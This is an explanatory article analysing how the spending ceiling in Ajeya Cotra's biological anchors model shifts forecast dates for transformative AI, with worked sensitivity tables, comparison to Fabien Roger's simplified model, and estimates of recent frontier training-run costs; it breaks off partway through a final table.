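# How sensitive biological anchors arrival dates are to the spending ceiling

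## What is the biological anchors model, and what does its spending ceiling do?

The biological anchors model is a method for forecasting when transformative artificial intelligence (TAI) might become possible. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, published it in 2020 in a draft report of more than 200 pages, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. TAI here means AI that changes the world economy about as much as the industrial revolution did. In an interview with the podcaster Filan, Cotra quantified this as growth ten times faster than today's, with the economy doubling every two and a half years instead of every 25 or so. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, calls the report the landmark AI timelines forecast of the early 2020s.

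The model's "arrival date" is the year in which one project could afford the computation to train a single AI model that, with many copies at work, would amount to transformative AI (TAI). It is not necessarily the year in which someone builds TAI. Training is the expensive trial-and-error process by which a neural network learns a task. The computation it requires is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer.

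Cotra chose computation because it is measurable and because it looked like the main bottleneck. The research group Epoch AI, in a 2022 summary of the report, notes that many of the methods behind modern AI are decades old and began to outperform alternatives only once researchers had enough computing power to run them well. The date when a training run becomes affordable is still only a proxy for when transformative AI arrives, and it could be too late or too early. Cotra told Filan that a collection of specialised systems might transform the economy before any single model could, and that a lack of suitable data or training environments might delay progress long after developers could afford the computation. Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, a lay summary of the model, worries most about the second possibility, because a developer has to find a way to give the system a huge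 number of tries at tasks like scientific research, which may be prohibitively hard.

The calculation compares the computation TAI would need with the computation a project could buy. The spending ceiling limits the second amount, but its effect is hard to understand without the first.

### The computation TAI would need

Cotra starts from the human brain because it proves that general intelligence is possible. Her central estimate is that the brain performs the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, based on the reasoning that each synapse fires roughly once a second and does the work of one to ten operations each time. She then supposes that a transformative model built with 2020 methods would need about ten times as much computation per second as the brain, because human designs tend to be less efficient than evolved ones.

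That covers running a brain. What it took to "train" one is far less clear, and Cotra works with six hypotheses, the anchors.

Under the lifetime anchor, training TAI takes about as much computation as a brain performs from birth to age 32, adjusted upward. Under the evolution anchor, it takes as much as all our ancestors' nervous systems performed, back to the first animals with neurons. Three neural network anchors lie between these extremes. Each uses a network of roughly brain size and extrapolates from existing AI systems how much data it would need. They differ in the "effective horizon length", which is how long the system must act before anyone can tell whether it did well. This ranges from a second to about 17 minutes of experience for the short-horizon anchor, from 17 minutes to about 12 days for the medium-horizon anchor, and from 12 days to about 32 years for the long-horizon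 anchor. Under the genome anchor, the model has the brain's processing power but only as many adjustable parameters as the human genome has bytes.

| Anchor | Weight | Median FLOP needed with 2020 algorithms | Requirement halving time | Maximum algorithmic gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% | 10²⁸ | 3.5 years | 2 OOM |
| Short horizon | 20% | 10³¹ | 3 years | 2 OOM |
| Genome | 10% | 3 × 10³³ | 3 years | 3 OOM |
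| Medium horizon | 30% | 3 × 10³⁴ | 2 years | 3 OOM |
| Long horizon | 15% | 10³⁸ | 2 years | 4 OOM |
| Evolution | 10% | 10⁴¹ | 2 years | 5 OOM |

An OOM, or order of magnitude, is a factor of ten. The last two columns describe better algorithms: how many years they take to halve the FLOP needed, and how far they can ever reduce it. The weights add up to 90%. Cotra kept the other 10% for the possibility that every anchor is too low, and in her spreadsheet that share shrinks to 3% by 2100. (Epoch AI's summary has the short and long weights the other way round, 15% and 20%, and somewhat different medians for three of the anchors. The values here are those in Cotra's text and spreadsheet.)

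Each anchor has a wide spread around its median, and the six combined form the training requirements distribution, which covers about 22 orders of magnitude. Cotra told Filan that the weighting was the most subjective part and had drawn nearly all the criticism. She found that weighting all six anchors equally gave a similar median but quite different odds for the first five or ten years. She gave less weight to the cheap end because, if a million dollars could buy TAI, someone would very probably have bought it already.

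### The computation a project can buy

The other side of the model is a product of three terms:

affordable effective compute = FLOP per dollar × dollars spent on the run × algorithmic gain

The first two terms give the physical FLOP in the largest training run a project would pay for. The third converts them into 2020 FLOP. If better algorithms have cut the training requirement by a factor of ten since 2020, one FLOP does the work of ten 2020 FLOP, and the gain is 10. The probability of arrival by a given year is the share of the training requirements distribution below the affordable amount. Because algorithms improve at a different pace under each anchor, the model makes this comparison separately for each anchor, then combines the results using the anchors' weights.

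These are the inputs Cotra used in 2020. The right-hand column gives the growth rates in orders of magnitude per year, converted by hand so that they share one scale.

| Input | 2020 value | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar in 2025 | 4 × 10¹⁷ | |
| Hardware price halving time | 2.5 years | 0.12 OOM |
| Maximum FLOP per dollar | 10²⁴ | |
| Cost of the largest run in 2025 | $1 billion | |
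| Doubling time of spending | 2 or 2.5 years | 0.15 or 0.12 OOM |
| Spending ceiling | 1% of the largest economy's GDP | |
| GDP growth | 3% a year | 0.013 OOM |
| Requirement halving time | 2 to 3.5 years | 0.09 to 0.15 OOM |
| Maximum algorithmic gain | 2 to 5 OOM | |

For example, in 2025 a billion dollars at 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar buys 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about a twenty-fifth of the median for the lifetime anchor, which requires the least compute of the six. By 2050 hardware prices have halved ten times, so a dollar buys about 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Spending that doubled every 2.5 years would have reached about $1 trillion, but the ceiling of 1% of GDP limits it to about $510 billion (taking US GDP as $21 trillion in 2020 and growing it at 3%). That buys about 2 × 10³² physical FLOP. Under the medium-horizon anchor, algorithms have by then reached their limit of a thousandfold gain, so the run is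 equivalent to 2 × 10³⁵ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, about seven times that anchor's median. Under the long-horizon anchor, the same budget falls short of the median by a factor of about 80.

With Cotra's best-guess inputs, the model gives a probability of about 8% that TAI is affordable by 2030, about 46% by 2050 and about 78% by 2100. Epoch AI gives 47% for 2050 and reports that the probability reaches 10% in 2031 and 50% in 2052, but does not reach 90% this century. Cotra rounded the median to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision, and in 2022 she moved her own median to 2040. These sources give no probability for 2040. A straight line between the 2030 and 2050 figures gives about 27%, but this is only a rough estimate. Cotra thought the model's probabilities were too high in the near term, when unforeseen obstacles such as regulation could intervene, and too low in the far term, by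 which time researchers would probably have found other routes to TAI.

### Where the spending figures come from

The spending path is the projected cost of the computation for the largest single training run in each year. Cotra starts it in 2025 because she expected spending to rise rapidly before then and more slowly afterwards. To reach $1 billion by 2025, the cost of the largest run had to double about every six months. She thought this growth was consistent with the recent pace and with the resources of companies like Google. She also thought several firms could spend a few hundred million dollars on a run that only had to show promising research results. Her conservative figure for 2025 was $300 million.

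For the years after 2025, Cotra based her spending estimate on what a company could raise if it believed TAI was within reach. At the end of 2019, Microsoft and Alphabet each held more than $100 billion in cash, and Facebook and Amazon each held more than $50 billion. Such companies had a market value of around ten times their cash, close to $1 trillion, and Cotra guessed that one of them could borrow 10 to 50% of that, or $100 to 500 billion, for a single very promising project. If AI kept improving, these firms would also grow as a share of the economy, so by 2040 a company might put hundreds of billions into a project to train TAI. That money would also have to cover salaries, data and smaller experiments. Cotra estimated that a whole project would cost 2 to 10 times as much as its final training run, which left about $100 billion for the run.

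This is also where the two doubling times come from. In her report, Cotra derives "about two years" from the rise between $1 billion in 2025 and $100 billion in 2040, and Epoch AI repeats that figure. Her best-guess spreadsheet has 2.5 years. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* uses the 2.5-year figure to compare Cotra's inputs with forecasts from a 2022 tournament on existential risk. The spreadsheet gives this figure for the start of the period, but Cotra reviewed the comparison and confirmed that it made sense to read the figure as the doubling time from 2025 onwards.

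In a later post, *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?*, Hadshar admits to some confusion about why the two published doubling times differ by half a year. Hadshar suggests that spending doubles every two years until 2040, then more slowly as it nears the ceiling, and that 2.5 years describes the whole path. That may be right, though it would count the slowdown twice, since the ceiling has its own line in the spreadsheet. Rounding could also explain much of the difference. A hundredfold rise in 15 years is 6.6 doublings, or one every 2.26 years, almost exactly midway between the two published figures. A run in 2040 costs about $180 billion with the two-year doubling time and $64 billion with the 2.5-year one, compared with Cotra's $100 billion. The published 8, 46 and 78% are based on the 2.5-year doubling time.

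Growth of this kind cannot go on indefinitely, because a training run would eventually cost more than the whole economy produces. Cotra expected spending to settle eventually at a level that grows only as fast as the largest national economy. She assumed this rate to be 3% a year, similar to the American average over recent decades. That level is the spending ceiling. To estimate it, she looked at two large American technology programmes. The Manhattan Project cost about 1.7% of one year's GDP, spread over five years, and the Apollo programme about 3.6% over its four peak years. From these she assumed that the computation for one training run could cost at most about 1% of the largest country's GDP.

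The precedents support a figure of roughly this size, but not much more. Cotra's numbers come to about 0.3% of GDP a year for the Manhattan Project and 0.9% for Apollo. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, puts both at about 0.4% a year; its Apollo figure may be lower because it counts more than the peak years. A training run is also only one part of a project. If the final run costs 1% of GDP and the whole project still costs 2 to 10 times as much as the run, as in Cotra's ratio, the project costs 2 to 10% of a year's GDP. That is more than the entire Manhattan Project and, over most of that range, more than Apollo at its peak.

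Hadshar thinks 1% is closer to an upper bound than to a middle estimate, because governments might never take part on that scale and a private company could spend that much only if wealth had become very concentrated. Her median guess would be lower, though she agrees that a higher figure is unlikely. Some forecasters in the tournament argued instead that AI might grow the economy so much that no fixed limit on spending would hold.

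Cotra also considered tying the ceiling to world GDP, since companies operate globally and can raise money in more than one country. But she then wanted to lower the percentage to compensate, because global coordination would probably stay weaker than national coordination. National GDP also offered more precedents for comparison. She was fairly uncertain about the choice and described a more careful method, which would estimate the surplus a transformative model would create and the share its developer could keep, project the size of the leading firm, and work out how much that firm should rationally invest. She guessed that actual spending was more likely to fall below that amount than to exceed it, since companies can raise only so much capital.

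### Starting level, growth rate and ceiling

Three of the model's inputs describe spending, and writers use "willingness to spend" for all of them. Cotra's spreadsheet uses it for the ceiling. Hadshar uses it as the heading for the cost of the largest run in 2025 and the doubling time. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* uses it for the factor by which spending grows each year. Its verdict that Cotra was "pretty close" on willingness to spend therefore applies to the growth rate and doesn't address whether 1% of GDP is a sensible maximum.

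The distinction matters because the inputs act on different years. With the ceiling as a hard stop, the spending path is

spending in year *t* = the smaller of $1 billion × 2^((*t* − 2025)/*d*) and 1% of GDP in year *t*

where *d* is the doubling time. The year in which the two amounts meet is the saturation date.

A higher starting level raises spending by the same factor in every year before saturation. If the largest run in 2025 had cost $10 billion, affordable compute would be one order of magnitude higher in each of those years, and spending would reach the ceiling sooner. The difference would disappear once spending had reached the ceiling on both paths. A faster growth rate makes almost no difference at first and more each year, until the ceiling cancels that advantage too. The ceiling has no effect before saturation, but afterwards it is the only one of the three that affects spending.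 Doubling it to 2% of GDP would add 0.3 orders of magnitude to affordable compute in every later year in which spending had reached the new limit.

Reaching the ceiling also slows the growth of affordable effective compute. Under the medium-horizon anchor, with spending doubling every 2.5 years, this compute at first grows by about 0.39 orders of magnitude a year: 0.12 from cheaper hardware, 0.12 from bigger budgets and 0.15 from better algorithms. By about 2045, algorithms have reached their limit under that anchor, and growth falls to 0.24 a year. Spending hits the ceiling a couple of years later. After that, budgets grow only with GDP and add 0.013 a year, so total growth falls to about 0.13. At that rate, ten years of growth cover 1.3 orders of magnitude of the training requirements distribution, compared with 2.4 if spending had kept doubling.

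On these assumptions, the ceiling was about $240 billion in 2025, or 2.4 orders of magnitude above Cotra's starting level. With her inputs, spending does not reach the ceiling until the 2040s. In 2030 the projected run costs $4 billion against a limit of about $280 billion, so the ceiling has almost no effect on the 8% probability for that year.

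## How far do the dates move if only the ceiling changes?

How soon the ceiling starts to matter depends on the saturation date. Going from $1 billion in 2025 to that year's ceiling of about $240 billion takes 7.9 doublings. The ceiling itself rises with GDP, by 0.043 doublings a year, so

years to saturation = log₂(ceiling in 2025 ÷ cost of the largest run in 2025) ÷ (1/*d* − 0.043)

where *d* is again the doubling time of spending. With a two-year doubling time this gives 17 years, and a saturation date of 2042. With 2.5 years it gives 22 years, and 2047. Hadshar, in *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?*, prefers a three-year doubling time, which puts saturation in 2052, the same year as the published median.

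Part of that wait comes from economic growth. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* treats Cotra's ceiling as an important threshold but fixes it at $233 billion, about 1% of American GDP in 2021. Cotra's spending path would reach that fixed ceiling around 2041 if spending doubles every two years, or 2045 if it doubles every 2.5 years. Both dates are roughly two years earlier than with a ceiling that grows with GDP. The percentage of GDP matters more than this growth. Each tenfold change in the percentage moves the saturation date by about seven years with the two-year doubling time and about nine with the 2.5-year one, though it moves the arrival date much less.

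### A gradual slowdown

The formula above assumes that spending grows at full speed until it hits the ceiling, but in Cotra's spreadsheet growth slows on the way, along an S-shaped (logistic) curve. The difference shows up in her interview with Filan, where she changed the doubling time in her own copy and read out when spending reached 1% of GDP. The table compares her readings with two hand calculations: the year unlimited growth would cross the ceiling, and the year a logistic curve reaches 90% of it.

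| Doubling time of spending | Unlimited growth crosses the ceiling | Logistic curve reaches 90% of the ceiling | Cotra's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2033 | 2037 | about 2035 |
| 2.5 years | 2047 | 2056 | 2050 |
| 3 years | 2052 | 2063 | 2070 |

All three of her readings are later than a hard stop would allow, one by 18 years. They are also rough, because a curve that flattens out has no exact point at which it reaches its limit. She described the steady state as about $800 billion and still rising, and 1% of GDP does not reach $800 billion until about 2065.

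A simple formula comes close to a logistic curve with a rising ceiling:

1 ÷ spending = 1 ÷ unlimited spending + 1 ÷ ceiling

When unlimited spending equals the ceiling, actual spending is half the ceiling. The ceiling reduces compute by log₁₀(1 + unlimited spending ÷ ceiling) orders of magnitude.

In 2030 the loss is 0.006 OOM, or a little over 1% of the budget. In 2040, when the ceiling is $380 billion, the loss is 0.07 OOM with the 2.5-year doubling time and 0.17 OOM with the two-year one. Removing the ceiling would add at most 0.17 OOM to affordable compute in 2040, and nothing if the ceiling were a hard stop. By 2052 the loss grows to 0.63 OOM, because unlimited spending would be $1.8 trillion against a ceiling of $540 billion.

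### How many years an order of magnitude is worth

The delay caused by a loss of compute is the loss, in orders of magnitude (OOM), divided by the yearly growth of affordable effective compute. Once spending reaches the ceiling, hardware improvements and GDP growth together add 0.13 OOM a year, and the rest of the growth depends on algorithmic progress.

Under the short-horizon and medium-horizon anchors, which carry half the total weight, algorithms reach their limits around 2045. Growth is then 0.13 OOM a year, and a tenfold cut in the budget delays arrival by seven and a half years. If algorithms still added 0.1 OOM a year, total growth would be 0.23 OOM a year, and the same cut would delay arrival by a little over four years.

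The median lies in the 2050s, when only some anchors still have algorithmic gains to come. Weighting each anchor by how much it affects the probability at that point gives an average algorithmic gain of only about 0.04 orders of magnitude (OOM) a year. Total growth is then about 0.17 OOM a year, so changing the ceiling by one OOM moves the median by about six years.

Six years may be too low an estimate of the delay from losing an order of magnitude of budget. Marius Hobbhahn's *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* (2022) lists the median of Cotra's 2020 distribution as about 2052 and the 75th percentile as about 2085. The probability therefore takes about 33 years to rise from 50% to 75%, after taking about 13 to rise from 25% to 50%. Some of that slowdown comes from hardware prices, which level off later in the century. If they begin to flatten soon after 2050,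 the delay is longer than six years.

Without a ceiling, spending would still be adding 0.12 orders of magnitude a year in the early 2050s. Total growth would be nearly 0.3 orders of magnitude a year, so each order of magnitude would take only about three and a half years.

### How many percentage points an order of magnitude is worth

The training requirements distribution is so wide that a tenfold change in compute moves the probability only slightly. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* notes that the distribution gives non-negligible probability to everything from 10²⁴ to 10⁵⁰ FLOP. If 90% of the probability were spread evenly over the 22 orders of magnitude Cotra mentions, each would hold about four percentage points. The real distribution puts more probability in the middle than at the edges, so a tenfold change matters more in some years than in others.

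Cotra's live changes to the spreadsheet give two estimates of how much each order of magnitude of spending adds to the probability in the early years. Raising the cost of the largest run from $1 billion to $100 billion took the five-year probability from 3% to 10%, or 3.5 percentage points per order of magnitude. Shortening the doubling time of spending to one year raised spending by about 1.2 orders of magnitude by 2036 and took the probability for that year from 20% to 25%, or about four points per order of magnitude.

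For the later years, the published probabilities are enough to estimate how much each order of magnitude (OOM) adds. The probability of arrival rises 26 points, from 20% by 2036 to 46% by 2050. Over the same period, hardware adds 1.7 OOM, spending adds about 1.2, and algorithms add between 0.8 and 1.3 under the two heaviest anchors. The total is about 4 OOM, so each OOM corresponds to six to seven points.

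A second check uses a rough copy of the requirements distribution, made of six bell curves on a scale of orders of magnitude (OOM), one for each anchor, with Cotra's medians and weights. Each curve has a standard deviation of 3 OOM, chosen to fit her early figures.

| Year | Cotra's model | Rough copy |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 3% | 4% |
| 2026, with a $100 billion run | 10% | 9% |
| 2030 | 8% | 7.5% |
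| 2036 | 20% | 17% |
| 2050 | 46% | 51% |
| 2100 | 78% | 86% |

The copy works well up to about 2040, when it gives 26%, close to the earlier straight-line estimate of 27%. From mid-century its figures are too high. It gives about 3.3 points per OOM in 2030, 7.5 in 2040 and a little over 8 in 2050, though the 2050 figure is probably too steep. Reasonable working figures are 3.5 points per OOM around 2030 and 7 in the 2040s.

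In the copy, the value rises because the largest affordable run moves into a range where the anchors have more probability. In 2030 that run is equivalent to about 10²⁸ or 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. Only the lifetime and short-horizon anchors have much probability near there, and together they carry 25% of the weight. By the 2040s the affordable run is moving through the middle of the medium-horizon anchor, which carries 30% by itself.

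### Six ceilings compared

The next table applies these conversions to ceilings from 0.1% of GDP upwards. The figures are worked estimates, not published results. In each pair, the first figure assumes that spending doubles every 2.5 years and the second every 2 years. The saturation date is the year in which spending would cross the ceiling if its growth were unlimited. Changes in probability are in percentage points, relative to a 1% ceiling with the same doubling time. The medians come from the rough copy, adjusted so that Cotra's own inputs give 2052, the median in Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*. They are rounded to the nearest half-year.

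| Ceiling (share of GDP) | Saturation date | Change in 2030 probability | Change in 2040 probability | Median arrival date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2038 / 2035 | −0.2 / −0.2 | −2.5 / −4.1 | 2057.5 / 2057.5 |
| 0.3% | 2042 / 2039 | under 0.1 | −0.9 / −1.7 | 2054.5 / 2054.5 |
| 1% | 2047 / 2042 | 0 | 0 | 2052 / 2051.5 |
| 3% | 2052 / 2046 | under 0.1 | +0.3 / +0.7 | 2050.5 / 2049.5 |
| 10% | 2057 / 2050 | under 0.1 | +0.4 / +1.0 | 2050 / 2048 |
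| None | never | under 0.1 | +0.5 / +1.2 | 2050 / 2047.5 |

Any ceiling in this range changes the 2030 probability by less than a third of a percentage point. Cotra rounds that probability to the nearest whole point, so even a tenfold cut in the ceiling would probably leave the published 8% unchanged.

The largest change for 2040 is about four points, from a starting probability of roughly 27%, and it requires both the lowest ceiling and the faster doubling time. Without a limit, spending that doubles every two years would reach about $180 billion by 2040, while 0.1% of GDP is only $38 billion. A 0.1% ceiling allows about 0.6 OOM less compute in 2040 than a 1% ceiling, or 0.7 OOM less if both ceilings are hard stops.

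The median moves more, by seven and a half to nine and a half years between ceilings of 0.1% and 10%, but that is still a small shift for a hundredfold difference. Cotra similarly told Filan that a 10% ceiling shifts the whole curve up, but mostly in its middle and later parts, because within 15 years spending would not have converged even on the lower limit.

The table can also be used to compare ceilings based on national and world GDP. One percent of world GDP is about four times 1% of American GDP, or two more doublings. Using the higher ceiling would delay the saturation date by four to six years. The median arrival date would be only about 1.5 to 2.5 years earlier, because the extra money arrives gradually and cheaper hardware raises affordable compute under either ceiling.

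### Why a lower ceiling matters more than a higher one

With the 2.5-year doubling time, cutting the ceiling to a tenth delays the median arrival date by about five and a half years. Raising it tenfold brings the median forward by only two years, and removing it altogether brings the median forward almost no further.

One reason is that a higher ceiling can only restore the compute that the old ceiling removed, which in 2052 is at most 0.63 orders of magnitude (OOM). A lower ceiling has no such limit on its effect, because spending is already close to 1% of GDP by then and each further cut to the ceiling reduces it almost proportionally. A tenfold cut removes 0.9 OOM in 2052, and a hundredfold cut would remove about one OOM more.

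Different growth rates widen the gap. A project with a higher ceiling is still increasing its budget in the early 2050s, and at nearly 0.3 OOM a year it covers the extra 0.63 OOM in about two years. With a lower ceiling, the budget barely grows, so cheaper hardware and the last algorithmic gains have to make up almost all of the lost 0.9 OOM. At 0.17 OOM a year, that takes more than five years.

The ceiling also has little room to rise. Filan pointed out that spending can't grow by more than two orders of magnitude from 1% of GDP, since that would be the whole economy. Modelled spending stays well below that limit until after the median arrival date. With no ceiling and a 2.5-year doubling time, the median is about 2050, when the largest run costs roughly $1 trillion, or 2% of GDP. With a two-year doubling time, the median is 2047 or 2048, when the largest run costs about 5% of GDP. Ceilings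 of 10%, 50% and 100% therefore give nearly the same median.

Cotra says some readers found a trillion-dollar training run eye-popping, while others thought it would be rational to spend far more than 1% of GDP on transformative AI. If the second group is right, her median is about two years too late, or four if spending doubles every two years. If the first group is right, it is too early, possibly by considerably more. Hadshar's view that 1% is closer to an upper bound than a middle estimate also suggests the median is too early. A ceiling of 0.3% would move the median to about 2054 or 2055.

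The asymmetry also affects forecasts that include uncertainty about the ceiling. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* objects that the model uses single numbers for spending, hardware prices and algorithmic progress, so the final probabilities don't reflect uncertainty about them. One reader replied that including this uncertainty would put more probability in both tails of the distribution and so raise the chance of TAI by 2030.

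Uncertainty about the ceiling lowers the early probabilities, though the same may well not be true of the model's other inputs. Suppose a forecaster gives equal odds to ceilings of 0.1% and 10%, which are equally far from 1% on a logarithmic scale. With the 2.5-year doubling time, the 2030 probability falls by about 0.1 percentage points, the 2040 probability falls by about one point, and the median moves roughly a year later. The early probabilities fall because the higher ceiling barely raises them, whereas the lower one already lowers them.

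### A simpler model with two maximum budgets

Fabien Roger's *Simplified bio-anchors for upper bounds on AI timelines* treats the spending ceiling as one of its main inputs. Roger reduces Cotra's model to physical FLOP. He estimates that the largest run in 2020 cost about $10 million and assumes that spending triples every three years at first, then grows more slowly as it approaches a fixed maximum. He tries two values for that maximum.

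Roger's low spending ceiling is $1 billion, about one hundred-thousandth of world GDP. His high ceiling is $100 billion, about one thousandth of world GDP, or 0.4% of American GDP in 2025 on Cotra's figures. He accepts that a project could in principle spend much more by spreading the cost over many years. But capital is expensive, and he thinks spending will probably stay below $100 billion unless human-level AI already exists or is about to.

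He compares the affordable FLOP with several ranges and attaches no probabilities to the results. He estimates that a human brain developing over 30 years uses between 10²³ and 10²⁵ FLOP. His three ranges for evolution are 10³¹ to 10³⁵ FLOP for a highly accelerated version, 10³⁵ to 10³⁹ for one covering the whole history of *Homo sapiens*, and 10³⁹ to 10⁴³ for one on the scale of mammalian evolution.

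The maximum makes no difference to the first range, because runs costing about $10 million had already entered it. It does matter for the evolutionary ranges, though less than a hundredfold difference in budget might suggest. If the growth rate of spending decays exponentially, as Roger's description implies, the two paths are 0.2 OOM apart in 2030 and 0.6 OOM apart in 2040. Should hardware also keep improving at his trend rate of 1.35 times a year, the $100 billion path gets to 10³¹ FLOP in about 2052 and the $1 billion path in about 2059. By 2100 they stand at roughly 10³⁸ and 10³⁶ FLOP, both inside the *Homo sapiens* range. (These dates are hand calculations from his inputs.)

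Roger deliberately leaves out algorithmic progress. His argument assumes that AI developers will not be much worse than nature at turning computation into intelligence, and he thinks this is most plausible when they have the computation. If they got the necessary FLOP tomorrow, current algorithms would probably be not much worse than nature's. If they got it in 20 years, after a millionfold improvement in algorithms, he would be very surprised if today's algorithms had not been much worse than nature's. The expected progress therefore cancels out the estimated inefficiency of current algorithms, and counting only the progress would bias the forecast. Cotra told him that she found the assumption reasonable.

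Leaving out algorithmic progress makes the arrival dates more sensitive to the spending ceiling. Once spending has levelled off, each tenfold cut in the ceiling delays arrival by more than seven years, compared with about six in Cotra's model.

Roger's low maximum of $1 billion is also well outside the range in the table of ceilings. It equals Cotra's starting level for 2025, so spending in her model would not grow after that year. The 2030 run would cost $1 billion instead of $4 billion, and the probability for that year would fall by about two points. The 2040 budget would be smaller by a factor of more than 50, and the probability would fall from about 27% to 15%. His high maximum of $100 billion would lower the 2040 probability by only about one point.

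## What has the largest training run cost since 2024?

By Epoch AI's estimates, the two best-documented large training runs since 2024 each cost less than half the $1 billion that Cotra expected for 2025. These runs produced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI trained in 2024, and Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025.

Epoch AI estimated the cost of training GPT-4.5 by multiplying the number of chips by the length of the run and the hourly rent per chip. It estimated that the run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s (Nvidia's main AI chip at the time) for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. The geometric midpoints of these ranges are about 63,000 chips, 122 days and $2.12, which give a cost of $390 million, close to the usual round figure of $400 million. The uncertainty is large, since the three low ends give $130 million and the three high ends give $1.2 billion.

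Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours and cost $490 million. The chip-hour estimate relies largely on xAI's public statements, which are often vague. In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A developer may since have paid for a larger run without publishing enough for anyone to estimate its cost.

Cotra's model uses 2020 dollars, and American prices rose by roughly a fifth between 2020 and 2025. In 2020 dollars, GPT-4.5 cost about $330 million to train and Grok 4 about $400 million. Her best guess for 2025 was therefore 2.5 times too high (0.4 OOM), and her conservative figure of $300 million was closer.

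### Rent, purchase price and yearly budget

Epoch AI estimated the cost of training Grok 4 in two ways. The first used a rental price of about $2 per H100-hour. The second spread the purchase price of the chips over their useful life, counted only the months the run used them, and added electricity. Both methods gave $490 million, of which electricity was about $40 million. Either method suits Cotra's model, because her spending path covers the cost of the computation a run uses.

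The cluster's purchase price is much higher than the cost of the run. Epoch AI lists a data centre that Amazon built for the AI company Anthropic at $35 billion, with the computing power of 700,000 H100s, which works out to $50,000 per H100-equivalent. At that price, GPT-4.5's cluster would have cost about $3.2 billion, eight times as much as the run. OpenAI rented its chips, and they were free for other work after four or five months.

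OpenAI's total computing budget for 2024 was about $6.8 billion, close to the often-quoted $7 billion, with $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference (running finished models for users) and about $2 billion for research. The research figure is Epoch AI's guess. Press reports gave $1 billion after spreading the cost over "multiple years", and Epoch AI assumed two years, which doubles it. The underlying documents date from September 2024, so they include a projection for the last quarter. On these figures, GPT-4.5 accounted for about 6% of the year's computing budget.

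Most of the remaining research and training money went to experiments, synthetic data and models that OpenAI never released. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares OpenAI with two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, whose stock market filings disclosed their R&D compute spending. Final training runs accounted for 9.6% of that spending at OpenAI, 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one uncertain estimate for a video model, and falls to about 12% if its video models are excluded.

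These shares are relevant to Cotra's assumption that a whole project costs 2 to 10 times as much as its final run. OpenAI spent about ten times as much on computing for research and development as on its final runs, not counting salaries. Her range was reasonable, but OpenAI, the leading developer of the three, is at the top of it.

### How fast the cost has grown

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, reports that training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year but does not specify which kind of cost. The figure is consistent with the page's other trends. Training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and chip performance per dollar has improved 1.49-fold a year since 2023. Dividing the first rate by the second gives cost growth of about 3.4-fold a year.

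Other estimates of growth are lower. According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, the cost of the largest runs doubles every eight months, which is a 2.8-fold rise each year. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts the most expensive run in Epoch AI's database, using amortised hardware and energy costs in 2023 dollars, and finds a roughly tenfold rise since GPT-4 in 2023. If Grok 4 holds the record, that rise took two years and four months, or 2.7-fold a year. Averaged over the period up to July 2026, where the chart ends, the rise is twofold a year.

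Even twofold growth is well above the 1.3-fold or 1.4-fold that Cotra assumed from 2025 onwards. The fast growth she expected to end by 2025 may still be under way.

Part of this growth comes from longer runs. Epoch AI found that training time for leading language models has grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* defines willingness to spend as money for chips and data centres, and counts run length separately. In Cotra's model, though, doubling a run's length on the same chips doubles its cost, so longer runs are part of spending growth. The retrospective judges her spending forecast favourably without including the growth from longer runs.

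There are also signs of a pause. Grok 4 cost only about 25% more than GPT-4.5, roughly a year later. GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI, even though OpenAI's projected spending on computing for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Growth in a company's computing budget is therefore weak evidence about the cost of its main training run. Epoch AI attributes GPT-5's smaller run to commercial pressure, because a larger one would have taken more time, and it expected GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5.

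### From capital spending to a single run

Company capital spending is the best-known measure of the AI boom and the easiest to misuse when estimating the cost of a training run. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Amazon plans to spend $220 billion in 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. The total is up to $740 billion, or 2.3% of American GDP if GDP is about $32 trillion this year. Each company's spending is between about 0.5% and 0.7% of GDP.

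The $740 billion buys equipment that several companies will use for years, much of it to serve customers, so it does not show that spending on a single run has passed Cotra's 1% ceiling. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic rents from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so adding its computing budget to the $740 billion would count the same chips twice.

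The first step from the total to a plausible cost for one run is to estimate the yearly cost of the hardware. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts a typical one-gigawatt data centre at $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate. If everything in it lasts five years, using it costs about $8.5 billion a year, which is probably a little high because buildings last longer than chips. At the same ratio, $740 billion of capital spending provides computing worth about $165 billion a year.

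Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Research and development took 74% of OpenAI's computing budget in 2024. Anthropic's share was 60% in 2025, based on Epoch AI's figures of $4.1 billion for research and development and $2.7 billion for inference. Multiplying research and development spending by 9.6%, the share OpenAI spent on final training runs, gives the amount for those runs. GPT-4.5 accounted for about four fifths of OpenAI's spending on final runs.

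| Step | Share or assumption | Amount in 2026 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Capital spending by the four companies | 2026 plans | $740 billion |
| Yearly cost of using what it buys | five-year life, plus operating costs | $165 billion |
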